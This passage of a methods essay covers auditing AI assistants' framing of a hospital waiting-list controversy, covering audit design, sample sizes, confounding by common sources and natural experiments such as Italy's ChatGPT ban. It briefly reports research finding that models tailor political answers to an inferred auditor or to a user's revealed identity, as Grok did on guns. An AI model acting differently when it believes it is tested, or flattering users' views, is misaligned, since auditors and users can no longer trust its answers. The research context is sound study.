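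The step on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models at once, which is odd for the products of competing companies. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers queried in a fixed version. The Perplexity model in the study also changed version that day, so the researchers may have caused the step by editing their own software. Auditors need a dated log of changes to their own software to rule this out.

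The steps were also small. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about vote shares by explaining that prediction was impossible. Afterwards, its typical answer began with an apology and then gave much the same explanation. Researchers can use embeddings to find when answers changed, but they have to code the answers to learn whether the frames changed too.

Nogueira and colleagues (2026) ran a longer audit, with weekly queries over 36 weeks. According to Vasilyev, they found a small shift to the right in the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often when a company released a new model. The answers also became more hedged. Hedging matters for the study of frames because calling the hospital's scheme "contested" presents it differently from calling it unfair.

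### Changes that users could not see

Vasilyev audited consumer products through the same chat interfaces that ordinary users have. Twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, and to give a short reason for each score. He used a new temporary chat for each run. The audit produced 16,500 judgments and included three periods in which a service changed.

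| Service | Dates in 2026 | Visible sign | Change in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | A later training cutoff, if the user asked for it | Comments 16% longer; reforms rated as less contested |
| Mistral | From 27 September | A renamed option, then a missing one | Comments three to four times as long; milder scores and less confidence |
| Claude Opus 5, at two settings | 15–16, 18–19 and 21 September | None | "No effect" scores rose from at most 2.5% to 8% and 14%; twice as many comments with words of doubt |

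These changes would complicate a study of frames. Longer answers have room for more considerations, so a frame's document frequency could rise after a change like Mistral's even if the model emphasised the frame no more than before. Short-lived changes are also easy to miss. An audit run only on Tuesdays would have queried Sonnet 5 on 15, 22 and 29 September and found nothing unusual.

The evidence is weakest for Opus 5, because Vasilyev picked out the unusual days after seeing the data. To avoid testing a pattern he had chosen himself, he compared all the days before Opus 5.5 was released on 22 September with all the days from then on. The difference was still significant for 11 of the 12 quantities he measured. The company's published system prompt did not change during the experiment, and the cause is unknown.

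Apart from these episodes, the judgments were fairly stable. When two configurations were asked about the same action on the same day, they disagreed on whether its effect was good or bad in only about 4% of cases. For Gemini and the Claude models, answers 25 days apart were closer to each other than to another company's answers on the same day. But the most recent presidential action dated from January 2026, and answers about a new controversy are likely to change faster as new reports appear. The audit also used only one English prompt for each set of items, and three of its five configurations came from Anthropic and none from OpenAI.

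### Designing an audit

An audit of the waiting-list case should start with questions that people might really ask, in many wordings. Some readers would ask whether the sales are fair, others whether they are legal, and many would just want a summary of the story. If every wording mentioned fairness, the audit would mostly measure the question's effect on the answers.

The questions should also not look like a test. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be auditing them. In its experiment, models answered the same survey questions with no introduction, with introductions such as "As a progressive Democrat", and with one that identified the user as a university researcher studying AI. If answers depend on who seems to be asking, a list of bare survey questions may produce answers that ordinary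 users never see.

Each question needs a new session, with the assistant's memory of earlier chats turned off. In *Auditing Political Alignment*, users revealed a political identity while discussing abortion and later asked about gun control in the same conversation. Only Grok's answers on guns matched that identity. Asking one question per session also keeps the order of questions from affecting the answers. Vasilyev had chatbots judge a whole list at once. Their scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, probably because he reordered the list each day.

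Researchers can query a model through a company's programming interface, which lets their software send questions directly, or through the consumer website. Cen and colleagues used programming interfaces because the websites limited how many questions they could ask and used past chats to personalise answers. To use the websites, they would have needed new accounts every day. But the consumer product may have different instructions, search tools and safety rules, so its answers are closer to what the public reads. Vasilyev used consumer interfaces and managed only 20 runs a day. A sensible compromise is to collect a large sample through the programming interface and a smaller one from the website, then check whether the same frames appear in both.

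Researchers should match the location and language of their queries to those of the people whose letters and posts they are studying, since both can affect which pages an assistant finds.

The main questions have to stay the same so that answers from different weeks are comparable, but researchers can add others as the story develops. When Joe Biden left the presidential race, Cen and colleagues added questions about Kamala Harris and kept the old ones about Biden. A control question about an older dispute, such as the sale of kidneys, also helps. If answers about both kidneys and the hospital shift towards efficiency on the same day, the company has probably changed the model or its instructions. If only the answers about the hospital shift, new coverage is a more likely cause.

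For every answer, researchers should store:

- the full text, with the exact question and any earlier turns
- the cited links, with copies of the pages as they were at the time
- the product, the model name shown, the type of account and the settings, including whether web search was on
- the location, language, date and time

Cen and colleagues cut answers off after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) to save money, and many answers from models with web access ended before addressing the question. A study of frames that cut answers this short could miss the judgement or remedy they contained.

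The dates also have to be credible to people who don't trust the researchers, since anyone can alter the date on a file. On the day they collect the answers, researchers can deposit them with an outside archive or publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed a single letter. Publishing a hash lets them keep the answers private until the study is over and still prove that they had them on that date.

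### How many answers are enough?

Suppose researchers collect 100 answers about the waiting list and find the efficiency frame in 30. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.09

Here p is the share of answers with the frame and n is the number of answers. The true share is therefore probably between 21% and 39%. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many answers. Comparing shares over time takes even larger samples. If the share rises from 30% one week to 40% the next, with 100 answers each week, the margin for the difference is about 13 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

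Small samples are also poor evidence that assistants did not use a frame. If none of 100 independent answers compares the sales to a market for kidneys, assistants could still be making the comparison in up to about 3% of answers. If many people use the assistants, that rate could be enough to introduce the comparison to the public.

Repeated answers to one question are usually not independent. Cen and colleagues note that their daily samples were highly correlated and sometimes identical. If each wording is run m times, and answers to the same wording have a correlation of r, the sample is worth only this many independent answers:

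n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, ten runs of each of ten wordings give as much information as about 18 independent answers, and the margin grows from 9 points to 21. Two runs of each of 50 wordings give as much as about 67, with a margin of 11 points. Adding wordings is therefore better than repeating the same ones many times, though researchers need some repeats to estimate r.

Repeats also have to be spread over time. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, tested one of its datasets for drift and found that the stored timestamps covered only 36 minutes, so the test could show that the answers were stable over that period but not over a week or a month.

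Auditing assistants can be inexpensive. *The Dice Roll Method* estimates that asking three models 50 questions 20 times each would cost $15, assuming half a cent per call. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 on their much larger audit, in addition to $11,300 in research credits from OpenAI and Google. A daily audit of one controversy would cost far less than that, unless people had to collect most of the answers by hand from consumer websites.

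### What an audit leaves out

Even a perfect audit records only answers to the researchers' questions, so it doesn't show what people really asked. The resulting error can be larger than the sampling error. Suppose the fairness frame appears in 20% of answers to neutral questions about the sales and in 60% of answers to questions about the rich jumping the line. An audit with equal numbers of each would give an overall share of 40%. If nine in ten users asked neutral questions, the frame would appear in only 24% of the answers people received.

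Real conversations are also more personal than those in an audit. A woman who has told an assistant about her two-year wait for surgery may get a different answer than a new account would. She may also argue with the answer, ask for the other side, or have the assistant turn it into a letter. Researchers can write a few such conversations, but they can't cover the range of what people tell and ask an assistant.

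An audit also doesn't measure readership, so a stored answer is evidence of what was available but not of what people saw. It may resemble an answer that 50,000 people read or one that nobody else received.

### Logs of real conversations

Researchers can fill some of the gaps in an audit by asking people to donate their chat histories, which contain the real questions, the personalised answers and the dates. They can also interview the donors or compare the answers with letters the donors wrote later. But people who agree to share their chats may differ from other users, and they may first delete the conversations that matter most. Few people in a general sample would have asked about a local hospital, so researchers would have to recruit people who had followed the story.

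WildChat, the public collection of conversations in which Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in, is much larger and requires no recruitment. But its conversations all come from visitors to one website, who may not resemble the users of ChatGPT itself. A public log is also useful for studying a new controversy only if it is still collecting conversations when the controversy begins.

Some people make chats public through a sharing link. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 of these on the Internet Archive. People presumably share the answers they find funny, useful or shocking, so the collection is a poor guide to typical answers. Some may not have realised that strangers could read their chats, so researchers should consider whether those people would have agreed to their use in research.

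Grok's replies on the social network X are the closest thing to a public record of people's exposure to an assistant's words. When a user asks Grok a question in a public post, its reply appears in the same thread with a date and a view count, so researchers can see the question, the answer and what people wrote next. However, a view doesn't mean that someone read the reply, and people who ask Grok during an argument may already have chosen a frame. These short public replies may also differ from Grok's private answers, and they don't show what other assistants said.

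None of these sources replaces an audit, but the logs could show which questions people asked, and researchers could add those questions to the audit or give them more weight.

### Newspapers are closing their archives

Researchers also need dated copies of human-written sources, because an assistant may have taken its framing from a newspaper. These copies are becoming harder to find. In May 2026, Nieman Lab, a journalism research centre at Harvard, counted more than 340 local US news sites that limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories, according to Techdirt's *wayback machine* page. SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* reports that about 80% of the sites that restrict access are local newspapers owned by USA Today Co.

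Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive to train models. The New York Times told Nieman Lab that it blocks the Archive because the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others unrestricted access to Times content without permission. SAN writes that there is no evidence that companies have trained models on the Wayback Machine's copies, but The Week's *The Internet Archive is in danger* quotes Forbes as saying such evidence exists. Graham has called the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" and says the Archive works to prevent large-scale copying.

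Publishers keep their own archives, but an outside copy can show whether they revised a story after publication (Lozo, 2026, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's*). Such revisions could mislead a study of frames. Suppose a newspaper published a story under the headline "Hospital lets patients trade places in queue" and changed it three days later to "Wealthy patients buy their way to surgery". A researcher who found only the later version would conclude that the newspaper had used the fairness frame from the start, and might credit it with a frame that assistants had used first.

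The opposite error is also possible. If an audit saves an assistant's answer but nobody saves the newspaper article it came from, a frame that the assistant took from the article will seem to have originated with the assistant. Researchers can avoid both errors by saving the newspaper's reports, the hospital's statement and the early letters on the same schedule as the assistants' answers.

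## Why is agreement between assistants and the public not enough to show influence?

Any frame that the assistants' answers share with the letters about the waiting list could have come from a common source, such as the newspaper's first report. Even a complete archive of the answers and letters would not rule this out. Common-source confounding is the error of mistaking such agreement for influence.

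### How frames reach assistants and the public

```
        Press reports, official statements,
        campaign material, older debates
              |                  |
              v                  v
         Assistants ---(?)---> Public
              ^                  |
              |                  |
              +--- web search ---+
```

Assistants and the public can agree even if nobody takes anything from an assistant. Press reports, official statements, campaign material and older debates reach the public directly and reach assistants through training and web search. Frames also pass from the public to assistants, because letters and posts become web pages that assistants can find. The arrow with the question mark shows uptake, and the other arrows show these other routes to agreement.

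The diagram is simplified. Reporters also quote letters, and some columnists write with an assistant's help, so the sources at the top partly depend on what is below them.

### Perfect agreement without influence

Suppose researchers study the fairness frame on 20 public issues, and nobody takes it from an assistant on any of them.

| Issues | Press articles with the frame | Assistants' answers with the frame | Public posts with the frame |
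|---|---|---|---|
| Ten where the press uses it often | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Ten where the press uses it seldom | 20% | 20% | 15% |

The correlation between the assistants' figures and the public's is 1, the highest possible. Each extra percentage point in the assistants' answers goes with 0.7 more points in the public's posts, since (50 − 15) / (70 − 20) = 0.7. The assistants' true effect is zero, because the public's figures would still be 50% and 15% without them, but a researcher could easily report the effect as 0.7.

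Collecting more posts wouldn't solve common-source confounding, because it is an identification problem. The economist Charles Manski, in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), distinguishes identification problems, which would remain even with unlimited data, from statistical problems, which come from limited samples. Researchers in other fields have been working on versions of common-source confounding for more than a century.

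### Galton's problem and the reflection problem

In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs and other institutions across about 350 cultures. He argued that certain customs went together because societies develop in a regular sequence. Francis Galton, who heard him present the work, objected that some of the cultures might have borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from a common ancestor. The customs would then be copies of one original and would not count as independent evidence, as Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) explain in *Parasites and politics*.

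Galton's problem can make unrelated things look connected. According to *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, two independent traits are likely to correlate more strongly if they spread geographically than if they change at random. Earlier studies had linked high rates of parasitic disease to authoritarianism and other cultural traits, and Bromham and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 countries to check these links. Several, including the one with authoritarianism, became weak or disappeared once they accounted for how closely related the cultures were and how near they were to each other.

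In the waiting-list case, five assistants and 40 letters might all repeat one patient's complaint from the newspaper. A statistical test that treated them as 45 independent texts would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether people in a group behave alike because the group's average behaviour influences them, or merely because they have similar characteristics and surroundings. He called this the reflection problem. In his 2006 lecture, he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics or people couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

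A simple version of the model in Manski's 1991 working paper shows why observation alone may not be enough. Suppose everyone in a town reads the same press, and the chance that a resident uses the fairness frame is:

chance = b × share of residents who use it + c × share of press articles that use it

The frame appears in 60% of articles, and 30% of residents use it. If residents have no influence on each other, b is 0 and c is 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 60% = 30%. But b could also be 0.5 and c 0.25, which gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. In both cases, residents would use the frame half as often as the press, whatever share of articles contains it. Researchers therefore can't tell from these shares whether residents influence each other strongly or not at all.

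Assistants create a similar difficulty when they search the web. If their answers reflect what people have already written, the answers and the letters will resemble each other more over time, even if the assistants have no influence on the public.

### Who used the frame first?

Assistants can use a frame before the public does without having influenced the public. Suppose the newspaper publishes its report at six in the morning. By seven, an assistant has found the report and is repeating the patient's complaint to anyone who asks. Readers write their letters that evening, and the newspaper prints them two days later. The assistant used the fairness frame first, but the letter writers may never have consulted it. If assistants usually react to news faster than people do, they will use the frame first on many issues, whether or not they influence anyone.

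Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that timing can mislead in studies of friends too. In their example, two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey, or they may have become friends because both like thrills. Or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing, which is the equivalent of a common source.

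Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had no influence on each other. Each person had a hidden trait that determined how their behaviour changed over time, and people with similar traits were more likely to be friends. A friend's earlier behaviour still helped to predict a person's later behaviour, because it was a clue to the friend's trait and therefore to the person's own.

Other researchers had proposed testing for influence by looking at who names whom as a friend. If Ian names Joey but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey. Shalizi and Thomas ran their simulation 5,000 times with no influence in either direction, and still found an asymmetry of this kind in about 77% of the runs.

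Assistants may respond to the news sooner than letter writers do. This alone could make this week's answers predict next week's letters better than this week's letters predict next week's answers, so finding that pattern would not be enough to show that assistants influenced the letters.

Timing is more useful for ruling out influence. If letters compared the sales to a market for kidneys before any assistant did, assistants cannot have introduced the comparison, though they may have helped spread it later.

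### Adjusting for press coverage

Researchers could instead compare issues with similar press coverage, to see whether the public still uses a frame more when assistants do. In the 20-issue example, this is impossible if they measure the coverage perfectly, because the assistants' figures always match the press's. Any two issues with the same coverage also have the same assistant figures. A formula therefore fits equally well whether the 0.7-point slope is assigned entirely to the press, entirely to the assistants, or divided between them.

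If the researchers measure the coverage badly, the result can be worse. Suppose they rely on a small sample of newspapers and misjudge four of the 20 issues, recording two with heavy use of the frame as light and two with light use as heavy. Of the ten issues they record as heavy, eight really are:

| Issues recorded as heavy | Real share in the press | Assistants' answers | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|
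| Eight | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Two | 20% | 20% | 15% |

The recorded coverage is the same for all ten, but assistants and the public still agree perfectly. A regression that included both the recorded coverage and the assistants' answers would attribute the whole effect to the assistants and none to the press, because the answers follow the real coverage more closely than the researchers' measure does. The same may well be true in practice of an assistant that searches the whole web.

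Some sources won't be in a press database. A patients' charity might post a leaflet through people's doors and put the same text on its website, where an assistant finds it. A television interview or an old argument about private medicine could also reach both the public and the assistant. Researchers can adjust only for the sources they know about.

Adjusting for many characteristics may still not be enough to isolate influence. Aral and colleagues studied how an online service spread among users of an instant-messaging program. They matched people on 46 personal and network characteristics, then treated the remaining link between friends' adoption of the service as influence. Shalizi and Thomas point out that this link could still include the effect of any unmeasured trait that led people both to become friends and to adopt the service.

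Adjusting for press coverage can also remove real influence. If a columnist takes the kidney comparison from an assistant and readers take it from the column, the press is part of the route from the assistant to the public. Researchers who held press coverage constant would leave this influence out of their estimate.

### Comparing users with non-users

People who ask assistants about the hospital probably follow the news more closely than those who don't, so they may have read about the patient's complaint before they asked. Someone who is already angry about the sales may also ask an assistant to help write a letter. In both cases, users would mention fairness more often than non-users even if the assistant had no effect on them.

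Manski calls this the selection problem and recommends starting with what the data show without any assumptions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people consulted an assistant, and 60% of them use the fairness frame, compared with 40% of the other 700. Nobody knows what share of the 300 would have used the frame without an assistant, or what share of the 700 would have used it with one, so each share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

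| If everyone or nobody had consulted an assistant | Lowest possible share with the frame | Highest possible share with the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.3 × 60% = 18% | 18% + 70% = 88% |
| Nobody | 0.7 × 40% = 28% | 28% + 30% = 58% |

The effect of everyone consulting an assistant, compared with nobody doing so, therefore lies between −40 points (18 − 58) and +60 points (88 − 28). This range is too wide to be of much use, and it includes zero. Manski found that such ranges always include zero, so comparing users with non-users cannot establish an effect without further assumptions.

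Researchers can narrow the range by making assumptions, but readers have to believe them. If assistants never make anyone less likely to use the fairness frame, the effect is between 0 and 60 points. To conclude that the effect equals the simple difference of 20 points, researchers would have to assume that users and non-users would have talked about the hospital in the same way under the same conditions. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

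Agreement can also mislead if assistant users mostly talk to each other, perhaps because they work in the same offices. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of two social groups whose members were mostly tied to others in their own group. Everyone began with a choice made by coin toss, then people repeatedly copied a random neighbour. After 3,000 steps, one choice had become associated with one group, although group membership had no direct effect on anyone's choice. The direction of the association also reversed during a run. In the same way, a frame could catch on by chance among colleagues who use assistants, and a survey would link it to the assistants.

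### Shared errors

Textual critics, who reconstruct lost works from later handwritten copies, face much the same question when two manuscripts agree. Two manuscripts that share only correct readings need not be closely related, because the manuscript from which all the copies descend would already have contained those readings, as the University of Helsinki's *Common errors method* explains. Shared errors are much better evidence of a connection. According to Paolo Trovato's chapter in the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), Gaston Paris was the first editor to apply this principle systematically, in 1872.

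Seneca's satire on the emperor Claudius, for example, survives in three main manuscripts. In one passage, the oldest has "ac talibus", which fits the sentence, but the other two have "actibus", which makes no sense there. Many scribes could have copied the right words, but two are unlikely to have made this mistake independently.

A shared error is good evidence that manuscripts are related if scribes would not easily make it independently or correct it later. The University of Zurich's *Error, indicative or significant* notes that some scholars treat this as a matter of degree. Frames also vary in how strongly they indicate influence. Suppose 80% of letter writers who followed an assistant would mention fairness, and so would 60% of those who never consulted one. Followers are then only about 1.3 times as likely to mention it. But if half of the followers would use the assistant's odd label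 "queue trading", and only one in 1,000 other writers would think of it, followers are 500 times as likely to use that label.

This helps explain why the evidence is stronger for words than for frames. Nothing in the news of 2023 gave people a reason to say "delve", so its rise in podcasts is some evidence of copying. Many people could arrive at a frame such as fairness on their own, so its spread is weaker evidence.

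Assistants' factual mistakes could also be useful evidence. If an assistant wrongly stated that the hospital had sold 400 places, and letters repeated the figure, the letter writers and the assistant were probably connected in some way. But a shared error does not show who copied whom. Both manuscripts with "actibus" got the mistake from an earlier manuscript, now lost, and neither was copied from the other. The figure of 400 could similarly have come from an early version of the newspaper's report, later corrected, or the assistant could have found it in a reader's post. Researchers would have to check that the mistake began with the assistant and that the assistant hadn't written the letters.

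The rule has limits even for manuscripts. Bordalejo and Robinson, in *Manuscripts with few significant introduced variants*, describe two well-known difficulties. Unrelated scribes sometimes make the same change by coincidence, and a scribe may combine readings from several manuscripts (called contamination). Letter writers combine sources all the time, taking a fact from the newspaper, an analogy from a friend and a phrase from an assistant. Tracing the parts of a letter separately therefore makes more sense than looking for one source for the whole.

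Some textual critics compare all the differences between manuscripts, not just the errors. The website Textual Scholarship describes one such computer-based approach, the New Stemmatics. Researchers studying frames could similarly compare several details, such as the label, the analogy and the order of the arguments. A match on all of them would be stronger evidence of influence than a match on fairness alone, unless a single newspaper article contained the same combination.

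### Amplification and origination

Assistants can also influence the public with a frame that came from somewhere else. The test for AI-originated frames covers both what assistants add to their sources and the extra weight they give to what is already there, but a study of influence has to separate the two. Origination means introducing a frame that nobody had applied to the debate, while amplification means making an existing frame more common among the public than it would otherwise have been.

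Suppose the hospital defends the sales as efficient in its statement. Efficiency is the main frame in 40% of the coverage but in 70% of assistants' answers. Without assistants, 30% of letters would have argued from efficiency. If a fifth of the letter writers consult an assistant, and this makes each of them 30 percentage points more likely to use the frame, the share rises to 36% (30 + 0.2 × 30). The assistants did not originate the frame, but they account for six letters in every 100. Researchers who only traced the frame back to the hospital's statement would miss this effect.

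Assistants can amplify a frame even if they give it no more weight than the press does. In the 20-issue example, the fairness frame appeared in 70% of articles, 70% of answers and 50% of posts on the first ten issues, and assistants had no influence. Suppose instead that many people who asked an assistant would never have read the articles, and that without assistants only 45% of posts would have used the frame. The assistants would then be responsible for five of the 50 percentage points, but the observed figures would be the same. Perfect agreement therefore neither establishes influence nor rules it out.

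The newspaper and the assistant can both be causes. If an assistant found the patient's complaint in the newspaper and told a reader about it, the reader might not have mentioned fairness if either source had been missing. Because their contributions can overlap, there may be no correct way to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%.

Shared errors do little to reveal amplification, because an amplified frame is already in the sources and may reach the public without any unusual label or mistake. If the letters lacked such traces, that would be evidence against origination but would reveal little about amplification. To measure amplification, researchers need to estimate how common the frame would have been without assistants. To test for origination, they first have to search what people had already written about the sales. A single earlier letter that made the same argument would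 rule it out.

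## Which research designs can isolate the assistants' contribution?

To separate the assistants' influence from the newspaper's, researchers need evidence that the newspaper can't explain. This evidence could come from a mistake that only an assistant made, a month when an assistant was unavailable, or a random draw that decided which texts people could read. Researchers have used such evidence to study Go moves, hotel reviews, petitions and chemistry papers, and they could adapt most of these designs to study frames.

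### Features that only an assistant produced

A label that an assistant coined, such as "queue trading", or a reference that it invented can link letters to the assistant, much as a shared error links manuscripts. If an assistant supports its view of the sales with a 2019 report that doesn't exist, a letter that cites the report is probably connected to the assistant, because nobody could have found the report in a library. But neither a label nor a reference is good evidence if someone used it before the assistant did.

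Researchers could easily make the mistake of attributing the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in scientific papers to AI models. Nearly two dozen papers contained it or a close variant, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025), and GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 can also produce it.

But the phrase is older than the models. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, traces it to an error in digitising texts from the 1950s. A reader of Retraction Watch describes a two-column 1959 paper with "vegetative cell wall" in one column and "electron microscopy" in the other. Software could have joined the words by reading straight across the columns. A mistranslation between Farsi and English then seems to have put the phrase into papers from 2017 and 2019. Models probably learned it from web pages in their training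 data. The Conversation's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025) calls it a "digital fossil". The author of a 2024 paper could have got it from a model, a bad translation or an earlier paper.

Professional Go, a board game, has a much better human baseline, because records of past games show what people had already played. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat a human world champion. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. In each game, they found the first move that made the sequence new to their records. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first departed from the records at move 10 scored 50. Growing records push the score down because more openings become familiar, but it rose sharply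 after AlphaGo's victory.

Shin and colleagues also measured the quality of each human move by comparing it with the best move that another program, KataGo, could find. Quality changed little for 66 years, then improved substantially. Novel moves scored 0.61 points below other moves before the improvement and 0.09 points below them afterwards.

Memorising the program's moves probably does not fully explain the players' improvement. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to opponents who had just departed from its preferred sequence, where memorising the sequence would not have helped. Researchers could run a similar test for frames by asking letter writers about something they had not discussed with an assistant, such as selling places at a popular school. Those who had absorbed the efficiency frame might apply it again, while those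 who had only copied a phrase probably would not.

Shin and colleagues conclude only that AI "may have" improved human play. They had no comparison group of players without access to AI, but a gradual trend is unlikely to explain the improvement because the quality of play had been flat for a long time before it.

Arguments about hospitals are harder to trace because many were never written down and people can make the same argument in different words. Tracing is therefore useful for labels, mistakes and unusual analogies, but not for a frame as old as fairness. An assistant may also have written the letter that cites the invented report, so researchers would need to hear the writer use the same label, mistake or analogy without an assistant's help.

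### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks. Researchers can compare Italy with countries that kept access, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in the comparison countries

The method assumes that Italy would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the other countries. If a news story has the same effect everywhere, subtracting the other countries' change from Italy's removes that effect.

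*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT, with reviews of hotels in Germany and France. It found that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews written on desktop devices. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the ban, the share prices of Italian firms highly exposed to generative AI fell by about 9% relative to those of less exposed firms. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with similar developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. Data from after the ban provide a further check, because a real effect should weaken or reverse when access returns.

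These studies measured activity and share prices, not whether people's writing became less similar or used different frames. The ban was also incomplete. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that programmers had ways around it and could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) says that nobody had reliable data on how widely people used ChatGPT at the time. A small effect could therefore mean that few people had lost a tool they relied on.

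A short ban is also a poor test of whether people have adopted a word. It can stop people from publishing new generated text, but someone who has already picked up "delve" can keep using it. A fall in the word's frequency during the ban would mostly reflect the drop in generated text.

A ban is more useful for studying frames if a controversy begins during the ban. Researchers then have no texts about the controversy from before the ban, but they can compare texts written during it with texts written after access returns. Suppose the efficiency frame appears in 25% of Italian texts during the ban and 31% afterwards, while its share in France rises from 29% to 31%. The estimated effect of access is 6 − 2, or 4 percentage points.

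This test would probably have found little in 2023, because ChatGPT's training data came from 2021 or earlier and its information about a new dispute generally came only from users. A similar ban today would affect an assistant that can search the news, but people could easily switch to another assistant.

Service outages create shorter gaps in access. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses unexpected ChatGPT outages to study whether small investors act alike because they rely on the same system. To study frames, researchers could compare posts written during an outage with posts from the same hours on other days. The comparison would be misleading if a major news story had caused the outage by overloading the assistant, since the story could also change what people wrote. Like a ban, an outage of a few hours would mainly affect generated text.

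### Releases that reach some people later

Staggered releases allow a similar comparison without taking a service away. Corpus and colleagues studied the delayed release of Change.org's writing tool in Australia. Using 65 weeks of data from before the tool's introduction, they first checked that petitions there had followed the same trends as in the other countries. They got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with New Zealand and India added as comparison countries.

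The researchers measured the effect of access to the tool, whether or not people used it, so they didn't need to rely on an AI detector or compare eager users with reluctant ones. If access raises a frame's share by 3 percentage points and half of the people with access use the tool, the effect on users is about 6 points. This calculation would be wrong if non-users picked up the frame from users.

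Comparing languages or countries is harder when the groups differ in more than their access to AI assistants. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compares Wikipedia activity in languages spoken in countries with and without ChatGPT. This comparison could work for Wikipedia activity, but a new controversy rarely gets the same news coverage in two languages.

*Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) uses native English speakers as a comparison group because earlier research had found them less enthusiastic about ChatGPT. English writing quality improved among authors whose first languages were in the Latin and Ural-Altaic groups, but not among those whose first languages were Germanic. Some native English speakers also use ChatGPT, so the comparison probably understates ChatGPT's effect.

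A change at the time of a release is weak evidence that the assistant caused it if there is no comparison group. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) tested 175 features of headlines and links on news sites. Thirteen showed a lasting change after the release of ChatGPT or Copilot but not after earlier models. Another 91 also changed around the release dates of earlier models, such as GPT-2 and Gopher, which few journalists can have used. A study that looked only at the later dates could have mistaken all 104 changes for effects of the new assistants.

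### When the answers change but the news does not

A model update can change an assistant's framing without any change in the news. Suppose an archived audit shows that assistant A used the efficiency frame in 20% of its answers until 10 May and in 50% from then on, while assistant B's answers stayed the same. If both groups of users follow similar news, but only A's users then argue from efficiency more often, the press is an unlikely cause.

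This design assumes that the update had nothing to do with the dispute. It would fail if the company changed the answers because of public criticism, since that criticism could also influence A's users. An update may also attract different users or lead people to use the assistant for different tasks, as may have happened after the GPT updates that Qiu and colleagues studied.

The effect on the public may also be too small to detect. Suppose reading an answer with the efficiency frame makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to use it. A 30-point rise in the frame's share of A's answers would raise its use among A's users by 6 points (0.30 × 20), for example from 30% to 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 1,900 independent texts from each assistant's users before the update and another 1,900 after it, or about 7,600 in total. The waiting-list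 dispute would not produce that many, though a national controversy might.

### Comparing the users of different assistants

Even without an update, researchers can compare people who use assistants that frame an issue differently. If one assistant presents the sales as a matter of liberty and another as a matter of fairness, each group's letters should shift toward its assistant's framing. Comparing how much each group's letters change is better than comparing only the final letters, because the groups may have disagreed from the start.

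Qiu and colleagues' data allow this kind of comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but people chose which model to use. That choice could matter even more in a moral dispute, because people may prefer an assistant that shares their views. An assistant may also take on its users' framing rather than influence it. Grok, for example, adapted its answers on gun control to match the political identity users had revealed earlier.

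Researchers would do better to study people who didn't choose their assistant. For example, two similar employers might give their staff different assistants. Researchers would still have to check that the staff used the assistants for questions about the news and not only for work.

Comparing users of different assistants can detect only influence that differs between the assistants. Kim and colleagues found that models from five companies usually made the same main argument on an issue. If every assistant favours efficiency, their users may all come to favour it too, and the comparison would show no difference.

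### Experiments with Wikipedia and the press

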